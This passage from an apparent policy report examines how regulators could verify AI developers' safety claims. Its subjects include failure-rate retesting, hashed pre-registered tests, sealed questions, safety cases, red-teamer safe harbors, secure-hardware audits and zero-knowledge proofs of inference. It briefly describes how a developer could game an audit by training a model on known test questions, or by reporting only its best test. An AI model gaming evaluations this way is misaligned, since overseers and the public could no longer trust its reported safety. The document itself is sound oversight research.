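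If the investigator sends 200 new requests of her own, she should expect about two failures. Even if the true failure rate were 1.4%, she would see seven or more only about one time in forty, so seven failures would be a good reason to demand the clinic's transcripts. Under the old wording, the developer could have argued indefinitely about whether seven failures in 200 contradict the word "refuses".

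Her requests might be harder than the clinic's. To find out, she can send the app 200 of the clinic's own requests, chosen at random. If it fails seven of those as well, the difficulty of her requests doesn't explain the gap, and either the app has changed or the published figure was wrong.

Few parents will read the long version, so the download page needs a short one that links to it, such as "In our November test, the app gave self-harm instructions about once in 110 requests, and more often in long conversations." The short version has to keep the part about long conversations, because parents whose children talk to the chatbot for hours need that information most.

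### Old versions, test records and incident lists

By the time an agency reads a claim, the developer may have replaced the model version the claim describes. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that "Model 4.5" might be a different model tomorrow than it is today. Tang wants the name of every deployed version to include a digital fingerprint, so that outsiders can at least tell when the model has changed.

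To make a retest possible, the developer has to save the model's weights, system prompt, filters and settings together, and give the agency a way to send requests to the saved version. A model with 744 billion parameters takes up about 744 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which costs less than $20 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. The developer only needs to run the saved version when someone asks for it, and running it for a day on eight rented GPUs would probably cost several hundred dollars.

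The larger drawback is that thieves could steal any stored copy. Tang suggests that the developer place a copy in escrow and release it on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once public models have overtaken it on every risk the developer tracks. That could take years, so confidential access on request would be more useful to a consumer agency. A saved copy also lacks the memories that the live app had stored about each customer, so it can't reproduce everything.

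The 2,000 transcripts from the test would fit on any laptop, and the FTC's Workado order already contains a sensible list of what else to keep. Customers' conversations need more care, but a developer can often record the time of each safety alert and what staff did about it without storing a teenager's messages for years. Good records don't guarantee that a test was well designed.

Incident lists are easy to improve. A developer could avoid a dispute like the one over OpenAI's 80 private and 27 public incidents by publishing its definition of an incident and the period covered, and by numbering every incident in sequence, including those it keeps confidential. If the public list jumped from incident 14 to incident 19, readers would know that four were missing. The list would still omit incidents the developer failed to notice, so a short list could be the result of poor monitoring.

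### Locking the test in advance

A developer that chooses its test questions after seeing the model's answers can get almost any rate it likes. To show that it chose them beforehand, it can publish a hash of the questions before the test and reveal the questions later. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and with a good modern function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that produce the same string.

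With the common function SHA-256, the typing exercise "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" produces 64 characters that begin d7a8fbb3. Add a full stop at the end, and the string begins ef537f25. Free software does the calculation in an instant. For the teen chatbot, the procedure would be:

1. In September, put the 2,000 requests, the scoring rule and the planned number of runs in one file, and add a long random number.
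2. On October 1, publish the file's hash somewhere that records the date independently.
3. On November 3, run the test.
4. When an agency asks, hand over the file. A paralegal recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one. If anyone has changed so much as a comma, the two won't match.

The random number stops people from guessing the contents. If the file said only "pass mark: 95%", a rival could hash that text with every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. The random number and the independent date are both standard precautions. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) recommends them for companies that may later have to prove they own a model.

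A matching hash proves that the test didn't change, but the developer could still invent the score or train its model on the 2,000 requests. It could also publish ten hashes for ten tests and later reveal only the file with the best result.

An open register of every planned test addresses the last trick. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gives an example. The researchers locked five plans for three sets of tests and published all five hashes. For two of the sets, they ran a first round, changed the prompt and ran a second round, which produced their headline figures. This may have been reasonable, and readers can judge because the first round is on record.

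*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes rules for judging AI research agents, goes further by counting every test someone starts, even an unfinished one, against a fixed allowance for error. Applied to a safeguard, this would mean that a developer needs more evidence if it allows itself more attempts. To claim "fails less than 1% of the time" at 95% confidence, it needs 299 replies with no failures if it allows itself one attempt. If it allows itself five, it can split the 5% allowance into five parts of 1%, and then needs 459 replies with no failures within a single attempt.

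### Questions the developer never sees

Hashing the test questions doesn't help if the developer wrote them and trained the model on them. An outside body can hold the questions instead and release only the score. But if it runs the test through a normal account, the questions end up on the developer's computers. The developer can promise not to look at them or keep copies, and the outside body can replace some of them each year, but writing good questions takes skilled people a long time.

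The same secrecy helps with scoring. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes that independent testers commit to their scores before learning what they were judging. In its pilot, AI graders changed some scores after the blinding ended. The paper suggests recording the commitments on a blockchain, but a consumer agency could instead use a dated public web page controlled by someone other than the developer.

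A sealed test is also harder for the public to criticise. If the clinic's requests were too easy, or half of them weren't about self-harm, no outsider could tell. The holder should at least publish a few dozen retired requests and let the agency read the rest in confidence.

### Safety cases and reporting standards

A developer can support a broad claim such as "safe for teens" with a safety case, which is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. No single rate is enough to support such a claim. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how developers break a broad claim into smaller ones that they can test. The teen chatbot's case would need to show at least that the app recognises teenagers, refuses their requests and keeps refusing through long conversations, and that staff notice and fix failures quickly.

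Writing this down tends to expose a missing step. Suppose the app fails 1% of the time on accounts it treats as teenagers' and 6% of the time on accounts it treats as adults', and it mistakes one teenager in ten for an adult. The failure rate for teenagers is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6%, or 1.5%, which is 50% higher than the 1% the developer would have advertised. The increase comes from errors in the age check, which a test of refusals on teen accounts would not detect.

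A safety case also makes assumptions visible. The misuse example assumes that the developer can notice a growing risk and reduce it within a month, a figure it describes as an arbitrary placeholder. An agency could compare the figure in a real safety case with the time the company's last few fixes took.

The main drawback of a safety case is the expert time it requires, and a long document can make a weak argument look strong. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises frontier AI developers' safety cases for departing from methods that other safety-critical industries have used for decades. A lawyer can still use an imperfect safety case as an index to the evidence, since each sub-claim should lead to a document and a person who can explain it.

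*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, lists 28 criteria, in six categories, for what a developer should disclose about its tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities, and includes examples of good reporting. Following it takes little extra work for a company that ran the tests properly. But it covers only what models can do in chemistry and biology, so a developer could meet all 28 criteria without disclosing anything about self-harm, bias or how well its filters work.

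*Evaluation Cards* (2026) offers a more general framework, based on 52 papers and 12 interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff. The interviewers asked which items people could not work without and which were only nice to have. An agency could usefully ask the same question before requiring developers to fill in a long form. To check a claim about refusals, it would need the request set and the scoring rule.

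### Protection for outside testers

Outsiders who test safeguards usually have to break a developer's terms of use, and they risk losing their accounts or being threatened with legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asks developers to promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly, and not to close their accounts for doing so. It also argues that the company should not be the only judge of good faith, which Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time.

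Keeping the promises costs a developer little beyond paying staff to tell real researchers from criminals posing as researchers. The promises cannot protect anyone from the criminal law.

Requiring researchers to register first can also spoil the test, because the developer then knows which accounts to treat gently or watch closely, and the researchers' results may not match what a customer gets. It would be better for developers to let researchers test from ordinary accounts, and to restore any account they close once the researcher shows what they were doing.

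### Audits inside secure hardware

The agency wants proof that the auditor's questions were run on the developer's model, but the developer won't hand over its weights and the auditor won't hand over her questions. Records, hashes and sealed questions don't solve this problem. Some processors can help by running a program in a sealed area of memory that even the computer's owner can't read. The chip then signs a statement, called an attestation, of exactly what software it loaded.

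*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how to use this for a safety test. The developer and the auditor first check the attestation to confirm that the sealed area contains the program they agreed on. The developer then sends in its encrypted model, and the auditor sends in her encrypted questions and scoring program. The sealed area runs the test, releases a single score, and signs a record that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring program. If the developer also serves customers from such hardware, each reply can carry a signature showing that it came from the model that received that score.

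The prototype ran a small Llama model, compressed to fit, on ordinary processors and produced fewer than two tokens a second, so 2,000 replies of 500 tokens each would take about six days and cost $58, compared with $1.20 on a normal GPU. The compressed model scored 51% on a test of general knowledge, against 59% for the full model, so its refusals might also differ from the full model's.

The hardware has improved quickly. Schnabl and colleagues wrote that secure GPUs could not yet work together on one large model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems that also encrypt the traffic between GPUs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

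Auditors can even look inside a large model this way. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that the think tank Pour Demain ran the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.1 on eight secure GPUs while recording its internal activity. Security made this about a third slower, but the total slowdown is larger because the recording tools are slow even without the security. In one set of timings, a task that normally took 0.45 seconds took 2.17 seconds with both recording and security. A roughly fivefold slowdown would still be acceptable for an occasional audit. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company sells the secure hosting that Pour Demain used.

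In August 2026, Google put a commercial model through a double-blind test. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see their prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI used unpublished prompts from the benchmarking group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by OpenMined, the nonprofit that supplied the software. A 2024 trial run by Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

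Google chose Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model it had released about a year earlier, so the pilot is better evidence of how the procedure works than of how safe Google's best models are. A consumer agency needs a procedure like this but may not have to build its own. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, the US government's AI testing centre has agreed to work with OpenMined on confidential evaluations.

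Everyone who relies on secure hardware has to trust the chip's maker, and the surrounding software can have vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker add fake devices with access to protected memory while the attestation still looked valid. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, has fixed it. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reports that current secure hardware offers limited protection against someone who can physically tamper with the machine, and that it generally isn't practical for running the largest models at scale.

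An attestation also covers only what went into the sealed area. If the developer loads the model without the app's filters and system prompt, the score applies to the model, not the product. The developer can load the filter too, and *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses attestation to prove that a filter ran, though this doesn't prove that the filter works.

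### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it, and nobody has to trust a chip maker. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) applied the idea to published test results. The developer publishes a hash of its weights, runs the test, and attaches a file proving that a model with that hash produced those answers. Anyone can check the file with ordinary software, and faking one is practically impossible.

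A developer should commit to a model before it sees the audit questions, if it sees them at all. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a process in which the developer sees the questions first. The developer could then train a model to pass that particular audit and truthfully prove that it is serving the model that passed.

These proofs used to be very slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one proof on a model with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic and several university partners released FlashProve, which handles a model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that it proves about 110 tokens a second on one GPU and that checking a proof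 takes about 17 seconds.

FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary use. That would be too expensive for a chat service that proved every reply, but it hardly matters for a test. At 110 tokens a second, proving 2,000 exchanges of 1,024 tokens would take just over five hours on one GPU. The agency would receive about 38 gigabytes of proofs and need about nine hours to check them.

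The main difficulty is that the proofs cover a modified version of the model. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, explains that normal AI arithmetic involves rounding that varies slightly with the hardware, so both Sable and FlashProve use a version of the model that works in whole numbers. Sable's version of a 32-billion-parameter model has the same most likely next token as the original only 86% of the time. One different token can change everything after it, so the developer would have to serve the whole-number version to customers for the proof to cover the output they receive. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, also notes that a FlashProve proof checks only one token of output by default. Users can choose to check a whole reply, but by a looser standard.

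*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the whole-number version by spot-checking the normal calculation. By default, it accepts a reply even if just under half of the computation is wrong or just under half of the tokens break the sampling rule. This is strict enough to catch a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model, but not to support a safety claim, because changing a few words can turn a refusal into an answer. Lowering the limit from half to a tenth makes each proof take about 6.6 times the resources.

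| Method | Model tested | Cost in the prototype | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure processor (Schnabl and colleagues) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on a GPU | Tested a compressed copy |
| Secure GPUs (McCann-Sayles and Verma) | GLM-5.1, 744 billion | 7% slower; 33% with recording tools | Trust in the chip maker |
| FlashProve (Pogorelec) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | Proves a whole-number version |
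| Sable (Solberg) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | Not zero-knowledge, so repeated proofs would leak secret weights |
| FlashProve-Next (Song) | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 450 seconds per proof | Tolerates large errors by default |

For an audit in the next year or two, secure hardware looks like the better choice because it is much cheaper and can run the same model that customers use. Zero-knowledge proofs would be worth the extra effort if the parties couldn't agree on a chip to trust. Neither method shows that the test asked sensible questions or scored the answers fairly.

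### What developers publish now

Recent system cards complete some rows of the template but give little detail in others. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports a rate of 91.5% but not the prompts used to measure it. Its GPT-5.3-Codex card is stronger on outside checks. Anthropic has been open about known exceptions, but it reports "high harmless response rates" without giving the numbers.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) is the closest thing to a systematic comparison. It checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each included useful details that the others lacked. All three were weak on example test questions and exact test conditions, the two things an investigator would need first. Those reports are old, but the missing prompts behind OpenAI's 91.5% figure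 suggest that the problem remains.

Few developers seem to routinely offer the means of checking described above. Tang notes that frontier models still ship without the kind of verifiable identity that operating systems have. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) objected that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. Google's pilot is a partial exception because outsiders wrote the questions, though Google chose which model to test.

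### Why a developer might prefer to stay vague

A company's lawyer could reasonably advise against the rewritten claim. It replaces one loose promise with a version number, a date, a count, a scoring rule and a statement about who did the work, and the company can get any of them wrong. Workado and Pieces both got into trouble over precise figures. The claim will also be out of date after the next release.

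The FTC and Texas objected in those cases to figures they believed the companies couldn't support, so the cases don't show that precision itself is dangerous. NGL also faced enforcement over its vague claim of "world class AI content moderation." A published failure rate, like a specific disclaimer, protects an honest developer from an accusation based on a single bad transcript. The lawyer's advice therefore best suits a company that has poor figures or has never measured them, which is the kind of company an agency would want more information from.

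Mandatory disclosure would take away developers' choice about whether to disclose. California's SB 53 requires disclosure only for catastrophic risks, and neither it nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report how often their safeguards fail on self-harm requests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers other ideas from state and federal lawmakers, the executive branch and the industry. A mandate can also produce vague documents unless it specifies the rows of the table. It must also define who is covered, because New York City's bias-audit law largely left employers to decide whether it applied to them.

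Lawmakers could instead reward testing with a legal defence, as Texas does for companies that find violations through their own adversarial tests. This would help answer the lawyer's objection, but a broad defence might protect a company that tested carelessly and filed the report. A narrower defence could cover only failures consistent with the failure rate and exceptions the company had published, and lapse if the company had hidden a worse result.

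Large buyers can act without waiting for a law. A school district could copy the seven rows into its contract and then sue for breach if a figure were false. Parents lack the bargaining power to do this. Even large buyers may not ask for such terms, since Evolv sold scanners to more than 800 schools on claims the FTC later called false. Developers have their own reasons to prove which model is running, because the same proof would reveal tampering by an attacker. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists internal security among the uses. But that gives developers no particular reason to publish how often the model fails.

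Mandatory disclosure therefore looks like the strongest of these replies for consumer products. An agency can impose a small version of it in any settlement, for example by requiring the company to publish its evidence, a requirement the FTC dropped from its Workado order.
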